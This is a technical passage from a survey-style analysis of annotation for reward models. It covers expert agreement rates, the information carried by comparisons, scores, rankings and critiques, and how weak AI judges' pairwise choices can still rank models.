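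How far the experts' 56.8% agreement exceeds chance depends on how ties were scored. Experts could call a tie or declare both proposals bad, and about 10.6% of the verdicts on overall quality were ties. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each side. If this means half credit whenever one expert called a tie and the other made a choice, two experts guessing in the same proportions would score 50.6%. The experts scored only about 6 points higher, for a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.13. If the 56.8% counts only exact matches, guessing would give 41%, and chance-corrected agreement would be about 0.27.

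Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, which is hard to reconcile with either reading. Alpha would be highest if as many disagreements as possible were mild ones, between a tie and a choice. But with exact matches at 56.8% and the same share of ties as in the whole dataset, alpha would be only about 0.39 even then. The 56.8% figure is safer to rely on, and it means that one expert's choice between two ideas only weakly predicts another's.

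The ranking built from these choices was nevertheless stable. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to more than 6,000 comparisons to rank 24 AI systems, then refitted it 200 times, each time using a random half of the experts. On average, the new rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking. Random disagreement about single proposals evidently averages out over hundreds of comparisons per system. But a preference shared by most experts would affect every random half, so the stability is not evidence that the top systems have the best ideas.

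### Matching the expert to the question

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, varied how closely the expert's knowledge matched the question. They first had five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, rank sets of three reports on computer science questions, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts judged each of 200 questions, and they agreed on 55.0% of the pairwise comparisons in their rankings, three per set.

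This figure counts it as a disagreement when one expert calls a tie and the other chooses a report. The researchers say that half credit for such cases would raise agreement to 82.9%, but half credit on the remaining 45% could raise it from 55% to at most 77.5%. Full credit could produce the 82.9%. If so, the experts chose opposite reports in about 17% of comparisons, and in another 28% one chose a report while the other called a tie.

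Agreement also depended on which systems wrote the reports, at 73.1% for two systems far apart in quality and 55.3% for the two best. In the studies of report-writing systems for which Hwang and colleagues list a percentage, agreement between annotators ranges from 55% to 84%. Differences in the systems and in how ties were handled could explain much of that range.

To test the effect of expertise, the researchers had experts judge questions under two further conditions. In one, four experts picked existing questions in or near their field. In the other, all five wrote questions about topics they knew intimately, such as their own research. Only one expert judged each question, so the researchers measured agreement with an AI judge rather than between people. Agreement was 51.6% for randomly assigned questions, 65.0% for questions in or near the expert's field and 57.3% for the expert's own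 questions.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. The fall in agreement from 65.0% to 57.3% is weak support, because it compares 60 judgements with 75 and a gap of that size could easily be chance. But agreement fell despite a change that should, if anything, have raised it, which counts in the conclusion's favour. The researchers had no access to the system Elicit for the experts' own questions, so they replaced it, and Elicit's reports had caused much of the earlier disagreement with the AI judge.

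Experts also saw the passages whose relevance they and the AI judge had assessed differently, along with any reasons the AI judge had given. They accepted the AI judge's answer more often on questions near their field than on their own questions, where they more often called the difference subjective. People who know less about a topic may be easier to persuade, so their acceptance is poor evidence that the AI judge was right.

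The five experts also wanted different things from a report. One expert's rankings followed her own assessments of relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. The two could disagree without either making a mistake, so low agreement between experts doesn't always mean low accuracy.

### From agreement to accuracy

It would be useful to know what 71.4% agreement implies about how often an annotator is right. Suppose that one report in each pair really is better, that every annotator picks it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

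agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving this for p gives

p = (1 ± √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For an agreement of 0.714, √0.428 is 0.654 and p is 0.827, so on these assumptions an annotator is right about 83% of the time. By the same method, 55% agreement implies 66% accuracy, and 90% agreement implies 95%. The equation has a second solution, 17%, so the 83% figure also assumes that annotators do better than chance.

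Even then, 83% is optimistic because it assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. If every annotator got an easy 42.8% of pairs right and guessed on the rest, agreement would still be 71.4% (0.428 + 0.572 × 0.5), but accuracy would be only 71.4%. If annotators are interchangeable and make independent errors on each pair, 83% is the highest accuracy compatible with 71.4% agreement, and any variation in difficulty means that accuracy is lower.

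The calculation also implies that Lv and colleagues' model has more room for improvement than they suggest. The model scored 65.7%, and they treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained to predict their annotators' choices. But they scored it against the majority of three annotators, and a majority is more predictable than one person. If each annotator is right 83% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time, so a model that always picked the better report would match the majority in about 92% of pairs.

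A shared bias does more damage to the inference than uneven difficulty. Suppose that in some pairs the worse report has a surface feature that attracts everyone, such as greater length, and that each annotator then picks the better report only 17% of the time. In the other pairs, each picks it 83% of the time. Agreement is 71.4% in both kinds of pair, so it stays the same however many pairs the bias affects:

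| Share of pairs with the bias | Agreement | Accuracy of one annotator | Accuracy of a majority of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.4% | 83% | 92% |
| 30% | 71.4% | 63% | 67% |
| 50% | 71.4% | 50% | 50% |
| All | 71.4% | 17% | 8% |

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can't distinguish between the rows because it would be 0.428 in every one as long as the reports appear in random order. Using more annotators would give a more precise estimate of the 71.4% agreement but wouldn't show which row applies.

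Annotators' errors are also least likely to be independent where the task is hardest. Two readers who can't follow a proof can judge it only by its presentation, so they will often make the same mistake, whereas two specialists who check Lemma 9 may make errors in different places.

To detect this, a researcher needs some items with answers established in another way. Findeis and colleagues created such items by planting factual errors in some pairs. Lv and colleagues, however, labelled their hidden test pairs by discussing them among themselves, so an annotator who shared the researchers' bias would pass.

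## How much a label tells the learner

An annotator who reads two forty-page proofs and chooses between them spends hours producing one of two possible labels. A score or a ranking can take more values, so it could tell the learner more. The learner is whatever draws conclusions from the labels, usually a reward model. Information theory can measure the most a label could convey and how much of that remains after the annotator's mistakes.

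### The most a label can carry

Bits measure how much information a label carries. Picking one of m equally likely options gives log<sub>2</sub>(m) bits, so a comparison of two answers or a verdict of correct or incorrect carries at most 1 bit, and a score from 1 to 7 carries at most 2.8. An annotator can put k answers in k! different orders (k × (k − 1) × … × 1), so a ranking carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(k!) bits, which is 2.6 for three answers and 4.6 for four.

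A label reaches these limits only if annotators use every option equally often and make no mistakes. About 80% of the answers that Bansal and colleagues collected scored 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, so each score could carry at most about 2.4 bits. Adding points to a scale raises the limit but doesn't make annotators better at judging. A scale from 1 to 100 allows 6.6 bits, but people identifying tones conveyed only about 2.3 bits.

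### Subtracting the noise

Suppose that Proof A is the better one in half of all pairs, and that an annotator picks the better proof with probability p. The learner's remaining uncertainty after seeing her choice is the entropy of her errors:

H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub>(p) − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

If an annotator choosing between two answers is right with probability p, her label carries 1 − H(p) bits, where H is the binary entropy, which is 0 if she is always right and 1 if she guesses. That is 0.53 bits at 90% accuracy, 0.12 at 70% and 0.007 at 55%. Close to 50%, the information is about 2.9 × (p − 0.5)², so halving an annotator's lead over guessing cuts the information to a quarter. For example, it takes about four labels from an annotator who is right 55% of the time to match one from an annotator who is right 60% of the time.

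A label also carries less information when most items have the same correct answer. If an annotator judges proofs with 90% accuracy, her verdict of correct or incorrect carries 0.53 bits when half the proofs are correct, but only 0.21 bits when nine in ten are, because the learner could have guessed most of the verdicts.

The formula is symmetrical, so a label with 10% accuracy also carries 0.53 bits. If an annotator nearly always picked the worse proof, her choices would be very useful to a learner that reversed them. But a reward model has no information that the choices are usually wrong, so it learns them as they stand.

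### One comparison against two ratings

When a score is wrong, it is usually off by a point or two, so the usefulness of scores depends on the size of the errors as well as how often they occur. A fairer way to compare the formats is by how precisely each one measures the difference in quality between two answers. Statisticians measure this precision with Fisher information, whose reciprocal is the smallest variance an unbiased estimate can have.

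Suppose an annotator forms an impression of the quality of two proofs, and the difference between her impressions equals the true gap Δ plus a normally distributed error with variance v. If she reports both impressions as exact scores, the difference between the scores carries Fisher information 1/v about Δ.

If she only reports which impression is stronger, she picks A with probability P = Φ(Δ/√v), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Fisher information in a choice between two options is

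(dP/dΔ)² / (P(1 − P))

The numerator is large when a small change in the gap changes the win rate a lot, and the denominator measures how random the choice is. When the proofs are equally good, dP/dΔ is 1/√(2πv) and P(1 − P) is 1/4. Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives 2/(πv), so the comparison keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the two scores.

A comparison keeps a smaller share of the information in scores as the gap in quality between the two answers grows. *A Lower Bound for the Fisher Information Measure* (Stein, Mezghani and Nossek, 2013) gives the general formula for the equivalent problem of a device that records only whether a noisy signal is above or below a threshold. By this formula, a comparison keeps 44% of the information when the gap equals one standard deviation of the error, 13% at two and 1.5% at three. If A is far better than B, annotators pick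 A almost every time and would do the same if A were better still, whereas scores would reflect the difference. A developer who only wants to know which proof is better loses nothing, because wide gaps are easy to judge correctly.

If scores and comparisons have the same error, two scores put a single pair in the right order exactly as often as one comparison does. Scores give more information only when the learner pools many judgements to estimate how much better one answer is than the other. For two proofs of similar quality, 100 comparisons give as precise an estimate as 64 pairs of scores.

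Comparing can still be more informative if it reduces the error enough. Let v<sub>c</sub> be the error variance when comparing and v<sub>r</sub> the error variance when rating. For close answers, the comparison is more informative when 2/(πv<sub>c</sub>) is greater than 1/v<sub>r</sub>, which means v<sub>c</sub> must be less than about 64% of v<sub>r</sub>.

In the earlier example of strict and lenient annotators, the error in each impression had a variance of 1, and so did strictness. The difference between two annotators' scores therefore has a variance of 4, while one annotator's comparison has a variance of 2. Comparing removes half the noise, which is enough to make the comparison more informative than the two scores. But when the error in each impression was 5 units instead of 1, the variances were 52 and 50. Comparing then removes only 4% of the noise, and the two scores carry about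 50% more information than the comparison. So an annotator who can barely judge the proofs may tell the learner more with scores, provided she can turn a vague impression into a number without adding much error, which the experiments on tones and lines give reason to doubt.

The 64% also depends on the coarseness of the scale and the number of answers. Real scales are coarse, which reduces the advantage of ratings. *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation* (2013) found that the information lost to rounding is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps. This approximation holds from about 16 steps upwards. For shorter scales, direct calculation gives a loss of about 4% with seven well-placed points and 19% with three. Annotators who use only the top three points of a seven-point scale are effectively using a three-point scale. Larger sets of answers favour ratings,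 because the learner can set one score against the scores of every other answer, while a comparison directly measures only its own pair. If annotators compare all pairs of ten similar answers equally often, each comparison gives about 35% as much information as two scores, assuming equal noise and no differences in strictness.

### A theorem and three tasks

Shah and colleagues, whose seven experiments found fewer errors in direct comparisons than in scores converted to comparisons, also proved a theorem about the final estimates. They assumed that d items have true qualities no further than B from their average. Annotators make n judgements in total, spread evenly over the items or over the pairs. A score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ<sub>c</sub>, and a comparison has one with standard deviation σ<sub>o</sub>. The theorem concerns the average squared error per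 item that the best possible method of estimation can guarantee in the worst case. For scores it is exactly

dσ<sub>c</sub>² / n

and for comparisons it lies between two bounds:

0.0008 κ dσ<sub>o</sub>² / n ≤ error ≤ (5/κ²) dσ<sub>o</sub>² / n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ<sub>o</sub>)(1 − Φ(2B/σ<sub>o</sub>)).

Both errors grow in proportion to the number of items and shrink in proportion to the number of judgements. Once there are enough judgements for the theorem to apply, which format is better therefore depends only on the noise and the range of qualities. It isn't obvious that the error from one-bit labels should shrink at the same rate as the error from exact numbers.

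The theorem's constants are too loose to show which format is better in realistic cases. Since κ is never more than 1/4, the theorem guarantees that comparisons do better only if their noise variance is below 1/80 of that of scores, and that scores do better only if the noise variance of comparisons is more than 5,000 times that of scores. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, extended the result to a wider class of models and left the exact boundary to future work. In the first paper, they advised measuring the noise in both formats on a few items with known answers, but such items are scarce on hard tasks.

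To test which format gives better estimates in practice, the researchers randomly drew five people who had compared and five who had scored, then estimated all the qualities from each group's answers. They repeated this 100 times and rescaled the true and estimated qualities to run from −1 to 1. The last two columns show the approximate share of pairs in the right order, converted from a rank correlation the researchers reported.

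| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Pairs in order, comparing | Pairs in order, scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 77% | 54% |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 76% | 65% |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 64% | 56% |

Comparisons did clearly better on city distances. Scores did better on spelling by 0.008, which is negligible next to the variation between draws (standard deviations of 0.12 for comparing and 0.21 for scoring). Even on spelling, comparisons were better at ordering the items, so the choice of format may depend on whether the developer needs to rank items or measure them. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula needs some of both, because it learns the sizes of gaps as well as their direction.

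The result on distances is less certain because the two papers report different errors for it. Both give 17% for direct comparisons, but for scores converted into comparisons the first gives 46%, close to guessing, and the second gives 20%. The papers apparently draw on the same experiment, since many of their other figures match. If 20% is right, people could order distances almost as well by scoring, and comparing did much less to bring out knowledge they couldn't express in miles. The poor pooled estimates would then need another explanation. Perhaps a few people made wild guesses in miles, which would ruin an average without changing each person's own ordering. The second paper also reports slightly less disagreement for scores than for comparisons on advertising taglines (42% against 44%), so comparing no longer does better on all seven tasks.

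### Rankings

A ranking of k answers contains k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so a ranking of four contains six. The ranking carries at most 4.6 bits, while six separate comparisons could carry 6, because some comparisons in a ranking follow from others. If an annotator puts A above B and B above C, we know A is above C without asking for another judgement.

One error in a ranking can likewise produce several wrong comparisons. In the running example, the annotator missed the flaw in Lemma 9 when she ranked the three proofs, which made two of the comparisons wrong. A learner that treats those comparisons as independent counts her one mistake as two separate pieces of evidence for Proof B.

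The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings without double counting. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, an answer's chance of being picked is proportional to e<sup>s</sup>, where s is its strength. For the order 1, 2, …, k, the probability is

P = ∏<sub>i=1…k</sub> e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> + e<sup>s<sub>i+1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>s<sub>k</sub></sup>)

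If proof A has a strength of 2, C has 1 and B has 0, an annotator picks A first with probability e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 67%, and then picks C over B with probability 73%. The true order (A, C, B) therefore has a probability of 49%, and the order she gave (B, A, C) has 7%. With two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Developers have used the formula to train reward models for chat systems, including those for Starling 7B and 34B, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

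*Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) derived a limit on how accurately anyone can estimate strengths from rankings. For answers of nearly equal strength, the result implies that a ranking of k answers is worth 2(k − H<sub>k</sub>) independent comparisons, where H<sub>k</sub> is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, not the entropy.

| Answers ranked | Comparisons contained | Most it can carry | Worth in independent comparisons |
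| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 bits | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 bits | 3.8 |
| 7 | 21 | 12.3 bits | 8.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 bits | 12.3 |

An annotator who reads four proofs and compares them in two separate pairs produces two comparisons. If she ranks all four, her ranking is worth 3.8 comparisons, much less than the six pairs it contains. When most of the effort is reading, as with long proofs, the ranking still gives almost twice the information of the two separate comparisons for the same work.

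Almost all of this benefit comes from ordering the whole list. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) showed that if annotators name only the best of k items, the number of judgements needed to rank a large set is of the same order for any k. Having them rank their top m items reduces that number by a factor of about m.

Developers can fit the Plackett–Luce model to rankings, or break the rankings into pairs and fit Bradley–Terry. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes both methods as established. Using pairs is simpler, but Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, warned that treating them as independent can lead to estimates that stay wrong however much data is collected. This problem arises with partial rankings, where annotators leave some answers unordered, and Khetan and Oh corrected it by giving the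 pairs unequal weights. With complete rankings, equally weighted pairs do about as well as the full model, according to *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017).

Hajek and colleagues also analysed a more cautious method, which breaks a ranking into pairs that share no answer. A ranking of four answers then yields only two comparisons, but they are independent under the Plackett–Luce model. In practice, ignoring the dependence between pairs that share an answer seems to do little harm. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reports that Lee, Yi and Oh found the Plackett–Luce model makes better use of longer rankings in theory, but breaking rankings into pairs was faster and performed better in experiments.

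An annotator probably judges nine answers less carefully than two, but all these figures assume equal care. Sorting k answers by comparing them in pairs takes at least log<sub>2</sub>(k!) comparisons in the worst case, or 5 for four answers and 19 for nine, and the annotator has to keep all the answers in mind. The experts who ranked sets of three research reports for Hwang and colleagues needed 45 to 50 minutes per set. In their 2015 paper, Shah and colleagues accept that noise increases with the number of options and cite a recommendation from psychology to show people no more than seven. They don't measure how fast the noise grows, and say that choosing the best number would take a more refined analysis. By the arithmetic above, ranking four answers is better than making two separate comparisons unless ranking nearly doubles the noise variance.

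### When more labels make the error more certain

A learner can overcome random noise in its labels if it has enough of them. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 comparison labels differed from what a noiseless judge would have chosen, yet the learned reward still followed the scaling trend that the theory predicts, with a slightly looser fit. The researchers suspect that it takes more labels for the noise to average out. If every label had the same chance of being right, 66.4% accuracy would mean that each carried 0.08 bits, so even these poor labels together carried a lot of information. But the researchers generated the errors with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better item always has more than a 50% chance of winning.

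On a hard task, an attractive surface feature can make a label less than 50% likely to be right. The table gives the probability that a majority vote picks the better of two answers when each label is right 55% or 45% of the time and errors are independent.

| Number of labels | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
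| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.07% |

Each label carries 0.007 bits in both columns. After 1,001 labels that are correct 45% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model scores the worse answer about 0.2 higher than the better one, with a standard error of 0.06. A developer would read this as a small but well-established difference. Collecting more rankings has the same effect, as does averaging more ratings when the errors are always in the same direction.

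A bias usually affects only some pairs. Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time on 70% of pairs, and 45% of the time on the other 30%. A single label is then right 62.5% of the time on average. If many labels are collected for each pair and the majority is taken, accuracy approaches 70% rather than 100%, because the majority ends up right on the first group and wrong on the second.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a model of how such labels arise. The log-odds of picking A over B (the logarithm of the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B) are

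η + β(R<sub>A</sub> − R<sub>B</sub>)

R is the value the annotator would give an answer after considering everything relevant, and β is the extent to which she notices the difference in R between two answers. η is a default, such as a preference for familiar formats, that influences her choice whether or not she notices that difference. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model assumes that η is 0 and that β is the same for every pair.

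In this model, a 50–50 split can mean that two answers are nearly equal, or that they differ greatly but annotators couldn't see the difference. The annotator who can't tell whether the quantity in Lemma 9 can be zero has a β near 0 for Proofs A and B, so her choice depends almost entirely on η, her taste in prose. When β is small, the information in a label is proportional to β², so halving β quadruples the number of labels needed. Even with no default, if annotators favour the better answer by 55 to 45, any method needs at least 81 labels to identify it with at most a 5% chance of error, and a simple majority vote needs about 270.

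More labels can't separate the three quantities either. Xing proves that, given suitable defaults, any ranking of the answers is consistent with any set of win rates. A learner therefore can't determine from choices alone whether annotators preferred an answer for its quality or its looks, even with a larger reward model.

Uneven attention can make the Bradley–Terry model rank answers wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, the best of three answers beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the second-best beats the worst 88% of the time because the difference between them is obvious. The 88% win rate raises the second-best answer's estimated strength so much that the model ranks it first.

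Xing tested whether real votes break the model in this way, using 15,001 votes between 32 chat models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Cyclic patterns, which no single set of strengths can reproduce, made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, against 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). But the best set of strengths lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. The cycles may also come from mixing different people and questions, and counting ties as half-wins weakened the result to p = 0.06. So the flaw is probably real, but it did little damage to that leaderboard. Chatbot Arena users mostly vote on questions they wrote themselves, and we can't tell from these votes how large the flaw would be on answers that voters can't check.

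Xing also measured the information in labels directly, using an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Some developers try to get this missing information by asking annotators how much better an answer is. The time people took to choose carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. They took 2.2 seconds on average for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Xing suggests recording these times to distinguish close calls from hidden differences. That may work for bars, where people can see the difference if they look, but a reader who never suspects Lemma 9 could quickly and confidently pick the wrong proof.

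### Why critiques have no bit count

We can limit how much the learner can learn from a score, choice or ranking by counting the possible labels. We can't do this for a critique, which can be any text. Length doesn't measure how much the learner can learn from a critique either, because the vague critique of Proof B was about as long as the one that pointed to Lemma 9.

In simple cases, we can count the bits a critique conveys. If a proof has 40 lemmas and exactly one is known to be wrong, correctly naming it conveys log<sub>2</sub>(40), or 5.3 bits, more than five perfect comparisons. But nobody knows in advance how many errors a real proof has, and the critique may point to a sound step. A critique's value also depends on the reader. A graduate student can check whether a variable can be zero, while a reader who can't follow the proof has to take the critic's word for it, and a specialist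 may have already seen the problem.

Researchers therefore measure critiques by how much they improve either the accuracy of a reader who judges the answer after reading the critique, or the quality of an answer after its author or a trained system uses the critique. The reader's accuracy can be converted back into bits. If a critique raises it from 55% to 70%, each of her labels carries 0.12 bits instead of 0.007, about 16 times as much. If a critique raises her accuracy from 45% to 55%, the bits per label don't change, but collecting more labels now leads towards the right answer.

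## Comparisons and scores from judges who cannot solve the task

Comparisons helped people who knew something about a subject but had no good way to express what they knew as a score. A judge who cannot solve the task may know very little that would help them compare answers. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) reports the most direct test of such judges, although all the judges it tested were AI models.

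### Ranking models on questions the judge gets wrong

The researchers used five benchmarks with known answers: MMLU Pro (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SimpleQA (short factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of reasoning tasks). They removed the options from the multiple-choice benchmarks so that the models had to write out an answer.

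They then ranked 10 to 27 models on each benchmark in three ways. For the true ranking, they marked the answers against the key. For the second, an AI judge without the key saw two models' answers to the same question and picked the one it was more confident was correct. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices. For the third, the same judge saw one answer at a time and called it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

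The error of a ranking is the share of model pairs that it puts in the wrong order, which is about 50% for a random ranking. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the judge, comparisons misordered between 6% and 9% of pairs on four of the benchmarks. The judge answered only 4.9% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, but its comparisons misordered only 20% of pairs on that benchmark, while its direct verdicts misordered 38.2%. The 11 models on SimpleQA form 55 pairs, so the comparisons made 11 mistakes and the direct verdicts made 21.

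The table gives the SimpleQA results for all five judges. The shares are converted from rank correlations that Remeli and Hardt report, except in the gpt-oss-20b row.

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Pairs misordered, comparisons | Pairs misordered, direct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
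| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |

The strong judge, o3, did well with both formats and slightly better with direct verdicts. The results for gpt-oss-20b fit the same pattern. Its comparisons gave a better ranking than its verdicts only on SimpleQA, which it could hardly do, and its verdicts were slightly better on the other four benchmarks.

Remeli and Hardt conclude that comparisons are more robust when the judge is weak, because comparisons did better for three of the four weak judges. But for one of the three, gpt-oss-120b, the advantage was only about one pair of models. For another, phi-4, the ranking from comparisons was not much better than a random one, and the judge's verdicts looked so bad partly because of how the researchers treated questions that models declined to answer.

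Models can decline to answer a SimpleQA question, and the Claude models declined 36% to 62% of them. The true ranking counts only accuracy on the questions a model attempted. Remeli and Hardt removed declined answers from the comparisons, but the judge had to recognise them when giving direct verdicts. phi-4 marked 77% of them incorrect, which pushed the Claude models down its ranking. The same difference in treatment may have widened the gap for gpt-oss-20b. The comparisons also provided more data, with about 10,000 comparisons against 5,500 verdicts, so each attempted answer was compared several times but received only one verdict.

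However, phi-4's verdicts also failed where declined answers were not the problem. On MMLU Pro, its verdicts misordered 55% of pairs, no better than chance, while its comparisons misordered 5%. This gap is much larger than any on SimpleQA, and it suggests that a judge's verdicts can be nearly useless for ranking even when the judge can tell quite well which of two answers is better.

### How poor judgements can produce a good ranking

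Suppose that model A answers a share a of questions correctly and model B a share b. When exactly one of their answers is right, the judge picks it with probability p. When both are right or both are wrong, the judge tosses a coin. Then

P(A wins) = 1/2 + (p − 1/2)(a − b)

Questions that both models get right add equally to a and b, so they cancel in a − b, leaving the share of questions that only A gets right minus the share that only B gets right. As long as p is above 1/2, the more accurate model wins more often.

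If model A is right on 50% of questions, model B is right on 30%, and the judge picks the right answer 55% of the time, then A wins 51% of comparisons. It takes about 6,800 independent comparisons to have a 95% chance of seeing A ahead. A judge who picks the right answer 80% of the time gives A 56% of the wins, and fewer than 200 comparisons are enough. Either judge can rank the two models correctly given enough labels, but each label from the first judge is barely better than a guess.

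A similar formula applies to direct verdicts. If the judge accepts right answers with probability h and wrong answers with probability f, the share of A's answers it accepts is

f + (h − f)a

The more accurate model therefore gets more acceptances whenever h is greater than f, even if the judge accepts nearly everything. This explains the exception in the table, gemma-3-27b-it. It accepted 91.3% of attempted answers and rejected only 294, so its verdicts were useless for telling whether an answer was right. But it rejected 7.6% to 21.6% of answers from each of the three least accurate models and only 1.2% to 2.2% from each of the three most accurate, which was enough to rank most of the models by accuracy.

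Remeli and Hardt treat this as a lucky correlation between the judge's errors and the true ranking. Nobody could have predicted it without the answer key, but comparisons from a weak judge depend on the same kind of correlation. Both formulas assume that the judge's error rates are the same for every model. This assumption failed when phi-4 rejected responses that declined to answer, because some models declined much more often than others.

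### Pairs with two right or two wrong answers

Almost 58% of the comparisons in the study involved two right answers or two wrong ones. These pairs add only noise in the formula above, so removing them should improve the ranking. It clearly did on two benchmarks, where the share of misordered pairs fell from 7.4% to 3.4% (GSM8K) and from 7.7% to 3.8% (BIG-Bench Hard).

But when the researchers kept only the comparisons where both answers were right or both were wrong, the model ranking was still fairly good. On average it misordered about 16% of model pairs, compared with 10% when they used all the comparisons. Even in this subset, the judge tended to prefer the more accurate model's answer.

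Remeli and Hardt traced part of this to echo, their term for a model failing to stop after its final answer. The model may repeat its last sentence many times, or write a new question in the same format and answer that too. An AI model checking for echo found it in 65% of the answers on BIG-Bench Hard. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Answers with echo were more often wrong, and judges favored them less. In almost half of the pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong, exactly one answer had echo.

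To test whether echo changed the judge's choice, the researchers took 500 pairs of answers without echo and appended three copies of the question and answer to one answer in each pair. The judge, o3, had originally picked answer A 65% of the time. It picked A 29% of the time when A had the added text and 81% when B had it, a difference of 52 percentage points. On 108 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the difference was only 7 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 21-point effect to a 6-point effect in the opposite direction, so echo may still have had some influence on these pairs.

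The researchers conclude that the judge relies on correctness when it can and on echo when the answers don't differ in correctness. The evidence supports this well for o3, a strong judge. A weak judge often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so it may choose between them based on echo, as it would between two wrong answers, but the experiment didn't test this.

Cues like echo can easily outweigh what the judge knows about correctness. In the example above, if the two models' errors are independent, both answers are right or both are wrong in half of all pairs. If A's answers are tidier and the judge picks A in 55% of those pairs, A's win rate rises from 51% to 53.5%, and more than two-thirds of A's lead comes from tidiness. If B's answers are tidier instead, A wins only 48.5% of comparisons, and B ranks first.

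On these benchmarks the cue happened to favour the better models, and nobody had trained the models to win the comparisons. The models also differed widely in ability, from some with under a billion parameters to Claude Opus 4. Echo can't help rank two strong models if neither produces it.

Other cues mattered less. Remeli and Hardt added terms to the Bradley–Terry model for length, headings, bold text, lists and whether the judge and the model that wrote the answer came from the same developer's model family. These corrections changed the rankings only slightly. The features may still have affected single choices, because an effect that helps strong and weak models about equally can change many labels without changing the models' order.

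### Choosing between answers from the same system

A developer training a system usually has a judge compare several of the system's answers to the same question. All the answers come from one model, so a tendency to prefer the stronger model's style can't help the judge pick the better one. The developer then trains the system on each label or on a reward model fitted to the labels. The accuracy of single labels therefore matters much more than it does when ranking models.

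Two recent experiments come closer to this situation. In both, AI models chose among their own solutions, so the judge was as capable as the system it judged rather than weaker. In *OpenDeepThink*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge its own programs for competition problems. On 500 pairs, it was 86% accurate when comparing programs and 59% accurate when judging them one at a time. The one-at-a-time judgments failed mainly because the model accepted too many wrong programs.

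The advantage of comparisons is less clear on the hardest problems. Zhou and colleagues selected 64 problems on which a single attempt succeeded only 11% of the time, and had the model write 20 programs for each. Forty comparisons led to a correct program on 23% of the problems, and 280 direct verdicts on 26%. At least one of the 20 programs was correct on 50% of the problems, so each format found a correct program on only about half of the problems that had one.

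When the researchers also let the model improve its programs over several rounds, comparisons led to a correct choice on 50% of these problems and verdicts on 41%. The researchers attribute the whole 9-point gap to better selection. But the two methods had produced different programs by then, with 36% correct in one set and 33% in the other, so a small part of the gap may come from the programs themselves.

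Repeated selection can also make answers worse if the judge chooses poorly. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many fields, the share of correct final choices fell from 58.5% to 54.3% after two rounds of improvement. The researchers report gains in mathematics, biology and physics and losses in the humanities and social sciences, and suggest that the method helps only where the judge can tell right from wrong. This is plausible, but the loss in the humanities and social sciences, from 75% to 50%, is two questions out of eight.

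Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, isolated the effect of seeing two answers together by using the same scale in both formats. A model scored its own solutions from 1 to 10, either one at a time or in pairs, and the researchers turned the paired scores into wins and losses weighted by the difference between the scores. On one set of programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B chose a correct solution 73.3% of the time with paired scores and 66.1% with single scores. Paired scoring also did better when both methods had the same computing budget. With 64 calls to write and judge solutions, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged about 45% on programming with paired scores and 33% with single scores.

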